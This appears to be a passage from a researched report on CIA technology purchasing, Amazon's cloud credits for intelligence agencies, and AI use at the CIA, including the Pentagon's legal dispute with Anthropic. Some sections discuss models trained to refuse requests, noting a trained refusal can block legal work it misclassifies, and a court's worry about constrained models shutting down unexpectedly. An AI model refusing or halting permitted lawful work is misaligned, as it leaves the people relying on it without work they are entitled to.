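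Without naming any suppliers, the CIA could show whether its technology purchases have become faster. For all purchases begun in a set period, such as the first quarter of 2026, it would need to publish the typical time taken to reach a contract and then an authority to operate, along with the number still unfinished. The same figures for 2024 would provide the missing baseline. The CIA should also separate new products from renewals, and agency-wide systems from small tools, because a shift towards easy purchases would lower the average time without making any single purchase faster.

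An average of six months for the whole process would be impressive. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which exists to buy quickly, delivers prototypes within 12 to 24 months, according to the CIA's page for companies. The comparison is rough, because a prototype can take longer to deliver than a finished product. Still, the CIA has stricter secrecy rules than the Pentagon's fastest buyers, so it should have to show its figures before anyone accepts that it buys faster than they do.

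Some delays are also outside the CIA's control because it depends on Congress for its money, which no internal framework can change. Tammy Griffith, the senior acquisition official at the NSA, told the same conference that Congress often starts the financial year on 1 October with only temporary funding. Software companies want payment for a full year, but the NSA may have money for only 87 days. It now schedules more of its awards for January, when it is more likely to have a full budget.

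### Speed and security

One objection is that some of the delay in buying technology protected the agency. Commercial software contains code from many sources, and a foreign intelligence service that breaks into one supplier's systems may reach all its customers. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the updates, including several US government departments. The CIA is an even more attractive target, and a breach there could reveal the identities of people who spy for the United States.

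Each part of the reform carries a risk. If central vetting wrongly approves a company, the mistake can spread to every office that relies on the result. When the officers who need a tool make the decisions, they benefit directly, but everyone who shares the network bears the risk. Cutting reviews is harmless if they were duplicates, but neither Ratcliffe nor Fragogiannis has specified which ones the agency dropped. Doubleday said it "remains to be seen" whether the CIA can balance speed and security. *The Intelligence Community’s Acquisition Revolution*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief that largely welcomes the reform, argued that the government has to "buy smarter" as well as faster, and build security into products from the start.

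Ratcliffe promised to take "smart risks" and "course correct", without letting perfection get in the way of good tools. Fragogiannis said her staff had to become "more comfortable operating in the gray" and stop relying on processes that "overbuild compliance". Griffith, at the NSA, similarly wants contracting staff to get the principles right and fix details later.

Slow purchasing is risky too. Officers who wait three years for a new system keep using the old one, whose weaknesses adversaries have had longer to study. A long assessment also gives less protection than it seems to. SolarWinds customers had already approved Orion when the malicious updates arrived, so nine more months of checks before the purchase would not have protected them. Continuous monitoring of products in use might have helped more, and an agency could use the staff time it now spends on duplicate reviews to do it.

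But "course correct" works much better for a bad purchase than for a security breach, because the CIA can replace a disappointing translation tool but cannot undo a foreign service learning an agent's name. The agency could sensibly use the fast route for tools that handle public information and keep a slower one for systems that hold the identities of its sources. Ratcliffe did not say whether the framework makes that distinction.

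One way to save time without skipping tests is to run them earlier. In September 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, published a draft guide to help federal agencies test commercial products before they buy them, according to *GAO Releases Draft Guide on COTS Testing & Evaluation* (Jamison, 2026). If the CIA did the same, it would run at least some of its tests before signing a contract, and would find out if a product could not run on its networks before paying for it.

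### Who checks the purchases

The CIA's own contracting officers, lawyers and inspector general do most of the checking, and the public sees very little of it. Outside the agency, the main overseers are the Senate and House intelligence committees, whose members and cleared staff can ask for classified details, and the appropriations subcommittees that provide the money.

Since December 2022, the CIA director has had 30 days to notify both intelligence committees and both defence appropriations subcommittees of any "novel and significant expenditure" under the agency's general spending power. Section 8 does not define the phrase, which leaves the director considerable discretion, and a routine software purchase almost certainly does not qualify. For "other transaction" agreements, the director of national intelligence must report to Congress at least once a year on how many the intelligence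 agencies made, with whom, for what purpose and for how much. If many of the nearly 400 purchases were made through such agreements, the committees will eventually receive the details that Ratcliffe left out, but they may have to ask for details of ordinary contracts.

The intelligence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, may lead to better figures. It requires standardised measures of how agencies adopt technology, according to *Policy Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*, a summary by Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government. If those measures include the time from requirement to authority to operate, Congress could compare the CIA with other agencies and with its own past performance. Doubleday noted that the act also calls for a strategy for acquiring emerging technologies across the intelligence community.

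Both committees have since approved bills for 2027. The Senate committee voted 14 to 3 in May, and Mark Warner, its senior Democrat, said the bill would strengthen both support for the agencies' use of AI and oversight of it (Senator Warner's office, *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House version would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community and give its inspector general new powers (Federal News Network, *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, 2026). The House committee approved it in a closed meeting on 20 July. Its Republican chairman, Rick Crawford, said the secrecy of intelligence work gave members "a heightened responsibility to conduct rigorous oversight" (House Intelligence Committee, 2026).

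Democrats will take control of both committees in January 2027, after their victory in the midterm elections. The new chairs will decide which hearings to hold and which documents to request. They could ask Ratcliffe for a list of the 400 purchases with dates and prices, but they may have other priorities. Intelligence Online's *La CIA de John Ratcliffe à l'épreuve du tsunami démocrate des midterms* (2026) predicts that the Democrats will question him about his record at the agency, Iran, his influence at the White House and the politicisation of intelligence. Faster purchasing has support in both parties, so the new majority will probably ask for more evidence that it works before trying to slow it down.

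## Amazon's cloud credits for intelligence agencies

Many intelligence systems still run on the agencies' own machines. On the day Ratcliffe spoke, Amazon offered to help pay for moving them to AWS. Its IC Accelerated Modernization Framework (ICAMF) provides up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030. Agencies earn the credits by moving "qualified" workloads (applications together with the data and computing power they need). The credits reduce an agency's AWS bill, so the agency cannot spend them with another supplier.

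Amazon's offer of cloud credits to all 18 US intelligence agencies was the only commercial offer linked to the speech that had a stated dollar value. Dave Levy, who then ran AWS's public-sector business, said the company had proposed it after a similar deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government. "It's like GSA OneGov, but for the IC," he said in Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). The GSA deal, announced in August 2025, offered civilian agencies up to $1 billion in credits (GSA, 2025).

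Amazon is also the source for the statement that the CIA will use the new credits, which Ratcliffe's prepared text does not mention. Whether he said so on stage makes little practical difference, because planning to use ICAMF does not commit an agency to anything until it moves something.

Split evenly among the 18 intelligence agencies, $1 billion would give each about $56 million over a little more than four years. The CIA could get far more if it moved more to AWS than the others, but even the whole sum is modest for this kind of work. Britain's tax authority is spending £473 million to move out of three old data centres and into AWS, according to *AWS Seeks to Remove the Friction Around Government AI Adoption*, a note by Bellamkonda, Winslow and Wuescher for the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group. That is more than half of what Amazon is offering all 18 agencies, though the British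 figure may include cloud services as well as the move.

### From an agency's data centre to AWS

An agency that keeps an archive of captured documents in its own data centre owns the servers and pays for electricity, cooling, guards, repairs and staff. It has to buy enough machines for the busiest days, so some of them stand idle on other days. To search the archive with a large AI model, the agency may also have to buy and install specialised chips.

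Engineers first assess the archive by listing its software and data, the other systems it exchanges information with, and the people allowed to see each part. Some programs can move almost unchanged, others need rewriting, and a few may have no users left. The agency also has to find out whether the archive qualifies for credits, and Amazon's announcement does not define the term.

The engineers then copy the data, rebuild the connections and test the new version. They usually run both versions for a while in case something goes wrong, so the agency pays for both. The new version also needs an authority to operate, and a slow security review can delay the whole move.

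For comparison, GSA, a civilian agency, had six months to move its main financial system to the cloud without interrupting service, according to AWS. The system held 30 terabytes of data, had 70 connections to other systems, and ran on more than 100 virtual machines (software that behaves like a separate computer). The archive would probably be harder to move than a civilian system of the same size, because everyone who handled it would need a security clearance.

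Amazon pays its share late in this process. Channel Dive, a trade publication, reported that the credits depend on migration milestones rather than signed contracts. David Appel, who runs AWS's government business worldwide, told Washington Technology that they reflect "post-migration value". The milestone probably determines when an agency receives a credit, and the agency's subsequent AWS spending on the migrated workload probably determines the credit's size, though Amazon's announcement gives no rate.

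According to AWS, an agency in the civilian programme needs a contract that lets it use AWS, and it receives the credits after certifying that it has completed certain milestones. If ICAMF works the same way, an agency must fund the move first and bears much of the loss if the move fails. Bellamkonda and colleagues report that AWS has promised to share migration costs and cover engineering work until an agency's most critical workloads are running, which may reduce that risk.

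Once the archive is on AWS, the agency pays for the storage and computing it uses for as long as it uses them. It saves the cost of the old system only if it switches off the old machines. Even then, it has to keep guarding and cooling the data centre if a few other systems remain there.

### What a credit is worth

The figures in this example are invented. The archive costs $5 million a year to run in the agency's data centre and would cost $4 million a year on AWS. Moving it costs $6 million, including the months when both versions run. AWS gives the agency a $3 million credit, which it uses in the first year.

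| Cost to the agency (invented figures) | Stay | Move without credit | Move with credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $5 million | $10 million | $7 million |
| Each later year | $5 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Total after three years | $15 million | $18 million | $15 million |
| Total after six years | $30 million | $30 million | $27 million |

The credit pays for half of the move and cuts the time the agency needs to recover its costs from six years to three. That could easily decide the matter for an official with a yearly budget. But the credit doesn't reduce later bills, and by the end of the sixth year the agency has used $24 million worth of AWS services, eight times the value of the credit.

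The result also depends heavily on how much the agency uses the archive. If officers start running AI searches over it and the yearly bill rises to $5 million from the second year, the agency never recovers the last $2 million of its moving costs. The move would then save no money, though it may still be worthwhile because the agency gets a much better archive.

Suppose a rival offers to run the archive for 10 percent less than AWS's original $4 million a year, but moving it again would cost $4 million. The agency would save $400,000 a year and need ten years to recover the cost of switching. AWS could therefore charge noticeably more than its competitor and still keep the customer.

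### How AWS got there first

AWS owes its position to a CIA contract it won in 2013 to build a copy of its public cloud on government premises and run it for the intelligence agencies. Five companies submitted proposals in July 2012, and the final choice was between AWS and IBM. The CIA put the price of AWS's proposal at $148.1 million and IBM's at $93.9 million, but chose AWS on 14 February 2013 because it considered AWS's proposal technically far better and much less risky.

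Press reports usually call this a $600 million contract. According to GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), $600 million was the most the agencies could spend in the base period of about five years, and options could extend the contract to roughly ten.

IBM challenged the award before GAO, which also hears disputes over federal contracts. In June 2013 GAO upheld two of its complaints, that the CIA had not compared one part of the two prices on a common basis and that it had relaxed a rule about virus-free software only for Amazon. GAO recommended reopening the competition and the CIA agreed, so AWS sued. Judge Wheeler ruled for AWS that October. In *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (Wheeler, 2013), the judge found that IBM had had no chance of winning and appeared to have deliberately changed a price to create grounds for a protest.

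Over the next decade, AWS built regions, or groups of data centres, for classified work, with no connection to the public internet. In *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*, AWS dates the first Top Secret region to 2014 and the first Secret region to 2017. Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021) reported that AWS announced a second Top Secret region in December 2021, more than 1,000 miles from the original in northern Virginia. A second Secret region opened on 22 October 2025. Having regions far apart lets an agency keep working if a disaster or an attack disables one. Cleared US citizens staff the AWS Top Secret cloud around the clock.

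The Secret region let the agencies use Amazon's cloud for material classified as secret but not top secret, which they handle a great deal of. Teresa Smetzer, then director of digital futures at the CIA, said in 2017 that the region gave them "a common set of tools" for every level of classification, according to FedScoop's *AWS Secret Region 'game changing' for intelligence community, CIA official says*. No other commercial cloud company could offer that at the time.

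In November 2025 Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and high-performance computing for the US government, and planned to break ground in 2026 on data centres that will draw 1.3 gigawatts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025). Amazon needs customers for this capacity, which helps explain why it would give away credits.

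### A contract for five companies

To avoid relying on one company indefinitely, the CIA awarded the Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E) contract to AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM in November 2020. The five compete for individual pieces of work, called task orders, at every level of classification. The CIA never disclosed a ceiling on the contract's value, but its earlier documents put the value at "tens of billions" of dollars over 15 years, according to Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020).

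Cornillie suggested in *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal* that the CIA made the change because new tools had made it easier to manage systems across several clouds, and because a shared contract could spare it lawsuits like those that had stalled the Pentagon's JEDI programme. The Pentagon had awarded that $10 billion contract to Microsoft alone, and Amazon was among the companies that sued over it.

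In 2020 AWS was still the only one of the five that could host top-secret work, with Microsoft the closest behind, according to Nextgov's *CIA Awards Secret Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract* (2020). Microsoft had caught up by 2022, when Forrester's *The DoD Announces The Winners For Its $9B JWCC Contract* described both companies as able to handle such data. Oracle now advertises top-secret services too. Agencies can therefore choose between suppliers for their most sensitive systems, which they could not do for most of the past decade.

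ICAMF runs through C2E and fits it in a narrow sense, because AWS is one of the approved suppliers and a discount is a normal way to compete. If an agency invites all five companies to bid for a task order, the other four can offer their own credits. But if it moves another workload under an order it already has with AWS, they may never get the chance. The CIA did not publish the contract, so outsiders cannot tell when an agency has to invite other bids.

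The offer fits the purpose of C2E less well. Google said in 2020 that the contract would ensure agencies "aren't locked into any single vendor". Agencies can choose among C2E's five suppliers before they move a system, but they have less choice afterwards, and ICAMF rewards them for moving as much as possible to AWS before the end of October 2030. C2E should last until about 2035, so agencies could pay full price under it for five years after Amazon's credits end.

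The Department of Homeland Security is also buying cloud services from several companies, in a programme called Cumulus, which shows how unevenly such contracts can divide the work. Edwards (2026), in *AWS Lands Potential $2.6B DHS Cumulus Cloud Acquisition Contract*, gave AWS's share as up to $2.56 billion. Two later reports by Edwards, *Oracle Books Potential $568M DHS Cumulus Cloud Contract* and *Google Public Sector Lands $876M DHS Cumulus Cloud Contract*, put Oracle's at up to $568 million and Google's at up to $876 million. AWS has 64 percent of the total for these three, but these figures are ceilings, and actual spending could be quite different.

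### Dependence and the cost of old systems

Dependence on a cloud supplier builds up gradually. Programmers use the supplier's own databases and security tools because they are convenient, and the software then won't run elsewhere without changes. Staff learn one system, and each security approval covers the software in a particular setting, so changing suppliers requires at least some new reviews. The agency then has less power to bargain over prices, and a technical fault or successful attack at that one company can affect a large part of the agency's work.

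Credits speed this up because Amazon gives them for moving onto its cloud but not for leaving it. Bellamkonda and colleagues wrote that AWS's incentives lower the cost of switching so much that the company "starts to look like the fast path". They advised public agencies to compare AWS's promised savings with at least one competing offer before committing. They worried more about another programme from the same summit, which places AWS engineers in customers' teams, because an agency may come to rely on the company's people as well as its machines.

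Amazon argues the opposite, that ICAMF frees agencies from "rigid vendor lock-in". It has a point, since an agency with a 20-year-old system may depend on a single manufacturer for spare parts and on the few people who still understand its code. The ten federal systems most in need of replacement also cost about $337 million a year to run, according to a GAO estimate that AWS quotes. AWS expects the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people and companies for access to secrets, to save $114 million over three years by moving its old systems to the cloud. The savings figure is a supplier's forecast, and neither figure covers the intelligence agencies' own classified systems.

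AI strengthens Amazon's case because large models need many specialised chips, which a cloud company can share among customers and replace as better ones appear. An agency with its own data centre has to buy the chips, find the electricity and guess how many it will need in three years. It could do that for a few important systems, but probably not for hundreds of old ones.

Old systems block the use of AI, which is a reason to move them to a modern cloud, but Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell those too. The best reason to choose AWS in particular is its long experience with classified work. The credit probably changes little for a workload that already exchanges data with others on AWS, because the agency would likely have chosen AWS anyway. It harms competition more where a rival would have been just as good.

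Using several suppliers protects a government from losing everything at once, but each system usually still depends on a single company. Sonia Patel, the British technology chief who spoke at the same summit, said her government uses several cloud companies by design. Its tax authority, however, is moving three data centres to one of them. An agency that takes Amazon's credits could limit the risk by asking the other C2E companies to match them, working out the cost of leaving before moving to AWS, and keeping a usable copy of its data elsewhere.

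### Rivals and results since June

None of the other C2E companies appears to have responded to ICAMF with a public offer. They may have made private ones, since they negotiate with the same agencies and don't need to advertise a discount. Levy, who announced ICAMF and had worked at AWS since 2017, left for Google in August, according to *Amazon Web Services' Dave Levy departs for Google* (Konkel, 2026), published six weeks after the summit.

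The Pentagon divides a $9 billion cloud contract among AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and it wants to open the next version to other companies, according to *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026).

No intelligence agency is publicly known to have moved a workload under ICAMF, and Amazon has not reported issuing any credits. Five months is a short time for a classified migration, and the agencies might keep a finished one secret. Channel Dive called it an "open question" whether the credits will change what agencies do, because classified projects can move slowly and agencies receive credits only after reaching the milestones. An agency that needs two years to plan and complete a move would have to start by October 2028 to finish before the offer ends.

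## Commercial AI inside the CIA

The Directorate of Mission Systems (DMS) now installs the products that the CIA has bought and approved, connects them to the agency's records and gets them to officers. Deputy Director Michael Ellis told the Billington cybersecurity conference on 8 September that the directorate exists "to deliver tech to our workforce to enable mission rapidly and efficiently" (Otto, 2026, *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*). Ellis, a former general counsel of the NSA, became deputy director in February 2025 (CIA, 2025). He has said much more in public than Ratcliffe about how the agency uses AI.

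### The sword and the shield

The old Directorate of Digital Innovation also handled offensive cyber work and open-source intelligence, which draws on published material such as news, broadcasts and social media. DMS does neither. FedScoop reported that the Center for Cyber Intelligence (CCI) took over the offensive cyber work.

Ellis said that making CCI a mission center had let the agency "focus priority on the cyber mission" and match its resources to it. In April he had claimed that the change was "paying dividends" by getting new tools into the field and opening up more priority targets, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). In September he cited the capture of Nicolás Maduro, saying that CCI's cyber operations had built the intelligence picture for it. He did not say how they located Maduro or how the agency confirmed the information. Even if his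 account is right, CCI might have done as well before it became a mission center.

Ratcliffe called CCI a sword and DMS a shield, which would together "deter, degrade, and disrupt attacks on our critical infrastructure". That description fits CCI better than DMS, because CCI can break into a foreign hacking group's systems and find out what it plans to attack. DMS protects the CIA's own networks, while the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI do most of the government's work to help American power and water companies defend themselves against hackers.

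The CIA has good reason to want a department that concentrates on defence. In 2017 WikiLeaks published hacking tools that a CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, had stolen from CCI, and an internal review found that the center had put building such tools ahead of securing its own systems. Under the new structure, DMS can press for security without having to produce hacking tools itself. But CCI still has to accept DMS's rules, and a mission center with a powerful chief may be harder to overrule.

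Ratcliffe did not say where the open-source work went, and neither did FedScoop or The Record, which both reported that the directorate had lost it. The Directorate of Analysis would be a natural place, since its staff rely on the material, but the CIA could also have made the unit independent. The work has continued. According to Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), an attendee's admiring account of Ellis's April speech, the agency increased its open-source reporting on emerging technology in 2025.

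The move matters to suppliers because the CIA's Open Source Enterprise developed OSIRIS, one of the agency's best-documented AI tools. Ewbank (2024), a former head of the digital directorate, wrote that OSIRIS shows how the CIA uses AI to sort, translate and transcribe large amounts of material, and that other intelligence agencies also use OSIRIS. A company with a better translation model would want to reach the people who run it, but Ratcliffe's speech doesn't indicate where they now work.

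### The data sprint

Commercial AI models are trained on public text and other material their developers collect. This doesn't include the CIA's secret files, so a model can use only the secret records it is given. When an officer asks a question, a search program usually looks for relevant records and passes them to the model, which uses them to write an answer.

Suppose an officer asks about an arms dealer called Yusuf al-Masri (an invented name). A 2019 cable spells it Youssef Elmasry. A scanned customs form has the name in Arabic, but only as an image. A photograph in another system is labelled with a number instead of a name and dated 03/04/2021, which could mean 3 April or 4 March. If the search finds only a newspaper profile with the expected spelling, the model will summarise it fluently, and the officer won't know that three records are missing. A more capable model would not help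 much, because the search missed those records before the model received anything.

Ratcliffe's "data sprint" to standardise the agency's records is meant to fix problems of this kind. According to The Record, he said the sprint was under way. He also promised to train officers to use the new capabilities.

To standardise such records, staff first have to find out which systems hold them and who is responsible for each. They agree on common formats for names, places, dates and sources, then convert scans and recordings into searchable text. Next they link the different spellings of al-Masri's name to one identifier, but keep the originals so an analyst can check the match. AI can do much of the conversion and suggest matches. People still need to check the doubtful ones, because wrongly merging the records of two men called al-Masri could make an innocent person look like an arms dealer.

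Secrecy makes this harder for the CIA than for a bank or a hospital. The agency limits many records to officers who need them for their work, and a search tool has to apply those limits before it passes anything to the model. Otherwise a summary could reveal a source to someone who isn't allowed to see the original report. Better integration would also let a disloyal employee or a foreign hacker do more damage, since one search may bring up what used to require access to several systems.

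Moving an archive to a commercial cloud does not solve these problems, because badly labelled records stay badly labelled. Ratcliffe gave no budget, end date or measure of success for the sprint. One simple measure would be to choose questions whose relevant records the agency already knows, then compare how many of those records its tools find before and after the sprint.

### In use, on trial and planned

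In April 2025 Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's AI chief, said the agency had already deployed generative AI on its top-secret systems, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Analysts used it to search and summarise material, and to generate counter-assumptions that challenged their own arguments. In September 2026 Ellis said the CIA was giving officers advanced models and increasingly pairing those models with real-world data, according to MeriTalk.

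He gave his most detailed account on 9 April 2026, at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that works on technology and national security. The table combines it with the other public statements.

| What the AI does | Stage | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts, translates and transcribes material, as in OSIRIS | In use | Ewbank, October 2024 |
| Summarises, searches and suggests counter-assumptions on top-secret systems | In use | Raman, April 2025 |
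| Gives officers access to advanced models, for unspecified tasks | In use | Ellis, September 2026 |
| Processes large datasets and translates, among some 300 projects | Tested in 2025 | Ellis, April 2026 |
| Generates an intelligence report | Done at least once | Ellis, April 2026 |
| Works as a "co-worker" in every analytic platform | Planned for about 2028 | Ellis, April 2026 |
| Works in teams of agents that officers manage | Expected within a decade | Ellis, April 2026 |

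The reports don't make clear what the 300 projects were. Defense One wrote that the CIA "had" them in 2025, while *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), Simple News Channel's copy of a Politico report, states that the agency "tested" them. A project could be a week's experiment or a tool for thousands of officers, and neither report gives the number that went into regular use.

Accounts of the AI-generated intelligence report differ more seriously. Simple News Channel called it "autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further in its headline. The hosts' summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, called the report "AI-assisted", which could mean a person did most of the work. Legal Tech Monitor described it as a milestone for the Directorate of Operations. That directorate's reports usually pass on what a particular source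 said, whereas the Directorate of Analysis compares many sources and judges what they mean. If Legal Tech Monitor is right, the model may have turned an officer's notes into a standard report. That is useful, but much easier than predicting whether a government will fall. None of these accounts gives the report's subject or says whether an officer checked it.

The planned AI co-workers would draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. Key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, and sometimes the only part a busy official reads. Ellis said AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but an analyst who starts from a model's draft may correct its errors and still accept its choice of main points. Commercial models could already do these tasks when Ellis spoke, so the CIA probably needs the two years mainly for security reviews,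 data and training.

Ellis told the Billington audience that AI brings "speed and scale" to cyber operations and can cut hundreds of hours of work to hours, but he did not describe any CIA operation that used it. Ratcliffe said more officers would have to become as comfortable with code as with human sources, but he did not say whether AI already writes code for them.

### What suppliers allow

Neither Ratcliffe nor Ellis named the models the CIA uses, but several companies serve US intelligence agencies. In 2024, Microsoft provided them with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud cut off from the internet. In November 2024, Anthropic, AWS and the data-analysis company Palantir announced that they would offer Anthropic's Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies.

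These companies publish usage policies that restrict what customers may do. In June 2024 Anthropic made an exception that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, but it kept its bans on domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. A CIA analyst could therefore have used Claude to summarise foreign reporting, but CCI's hackers would have had more trouble complying with the policy.

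A supplier can enforce such limits by writing them into the contract and ending the agreement if the customer breaks them, or by training the model to refuse certain requests. A contract is hard to enforce on a classified network, where the supplier usually cannot see what its customer is doing. A trained refusal takes effect immediately, but it can also block a legal request that the model misclassifies.

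The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the contract and later extended to training. According to the appeals court's opinion, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

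Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Hours later OpenAI "signed the deal that Anthropic wouldn't", according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its agreement also reflected human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon agreed with both principles. Trump told all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

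One of the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic involved the capture of Maduro, which Ratcliffe and Ellis both cite as a CIA success. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the capture. These reports are the best public evidence that a commercial AI model played some part in the operation, but they do not show that the CIA used it.

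### The case for each side

The government argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use a lawful tool. Otherwise, a company that can change a model's behaviour might veto an operation without the facts or responsibility for the result. The danger is greatest when lives already depend on the model. The appeals court called the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" deeply sobering, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

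Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Its contract openly stated limits on both uses, and the company says it has no back door or remote switch that could turn Claude off. Anthropic also says the designation punished it for its views on AI safety and has cost it billions of dollars in business.

Two courts applying different laws have reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one of Hegseth's two designations and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. Reuters reported that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

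On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It fell under a 2018 procurement security law, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to stop it from working. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" this from Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law does not require a bad motive. It considered the lack of a remote switch irrelevant, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. It also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

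Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other terms, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deliberate subversion and deception, not open enforcement of a contract. She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat.

The government's strongest argument supports buying from another company, which the Pentagon could have done without calling Anthropic a risk. The majority answered that a "clean break" was quicker and safer than examining every contractor's use of Claude. That concern is reasonable for contractors who build Claude into military systems, but under the majority's reading, any AI company that keeps limits in its products could face the same treatment.

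On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely. Writing on 20 November, he cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

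The surviving designation applies to the Pentagon's supply chain, not the CIA's. Trump's order to phase out Anthropic's products also covered the CIA, but Judge Lin blocked it. The CIA can therefore probably use Claude for its own work, though joint projects with the military would be difficult.

Anthropic's two limits would also affect the CIA less than the Pentagon, because most of the agency's work concerns foreigners. But the data it collects abroad includes some information about Americans. A supplier and the agency's lawyers could disagree about when searching a large collection becomes "mass surveillance".

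### Several suppliers

In April, Ellis took the Pentagon's side without naming Anthropic. He said the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" deprive it of AI tools, and would not let companies "dictate how and when the CIA will make lawful use of their technologies". Defense One reported that the agency was looking to use multiple vendors. In May, Michael said the Pentagon would never again be "single-threaded with any one model" and pointed to recent deals with eight AI developers, according to GovExec (2026).

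On 5 June, Trump made it government policy to use several AI suppliers, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is addressed to the CIA director among others. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says that under the memorandum, no company may disable, degrade or materially modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads are to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to update their purchasing processes, MeriTalk reported.

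The ban on unapproved changes addresses the fear that a supplier could switch off a model in the middle of an operation. It doesn't guarantee that the next version will behave as the CIA wants, so the agency still has to test each update.

Using several suppliers protects the CIA if one company withdraws, goes bankrupt or has a technical failure. It helps less if the best companies all insist on similar limits, or if one of them is well ahead. Ellis warned against thinking that any single company has "a significant advantage over others", according to Legal Tech Monitor. That same week, Anthropic announced a consortium to secure critical software, built around an unreleased model that the company said had found thousands of vulnerabilities. The difference between that model and the next best could have mattered to CCI and the defenders in DMS.

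Replacing a model also requires new security reviews, and staff have to rewrite instructions and find out where the new model makes different mistakes. Lawfare points out that software written with Anthropic's coding tool cannot be reliably identified afterwards, so an agency may be unable to prove that it has removed every trace of the company's products. The Pentagon's 180 days ran out on 2 September, but Huamani wrote after the ruling on the 25th that the Pentagon could "continue to remove" Claude.

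The companies want this business too, which gives the CIA some power over their terms. In November, Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) reported that AI firms were recruiting more former senior intelligence officials to help win public contracts and reassure the administration. A company with many government customers may hesitate to insist on a limit if it could lose all those customers as a result.

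### Human judgement and published safeguards

If the government decides which lawful uses to permit, its own safeguards matter more. Ratcliffe refuses to wait for a "risk-free approach" but also insists that people must decide. These positions are compatible if the agency experiments freely on tasks where errors do little harm, such as summarizing foreign newspapers, and keeps people in charge where errors could do serious harm. A mistaken identification, for example, could lead to an air strike on the wrong person.

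Public statements do not show where the CIA draws that line. Ellis promised that humans would make "key decisions", without defining them. Raman had said that the agency understands "when it's important to have a human in the loop", which implies that sometimes it is not. More concretely, a public directive on analytic standards for the whole intelligence community requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. The directive applies to the finished product however an analyst writes it, but it was not designed to catch sources that a model invents or relevant records that it misses.

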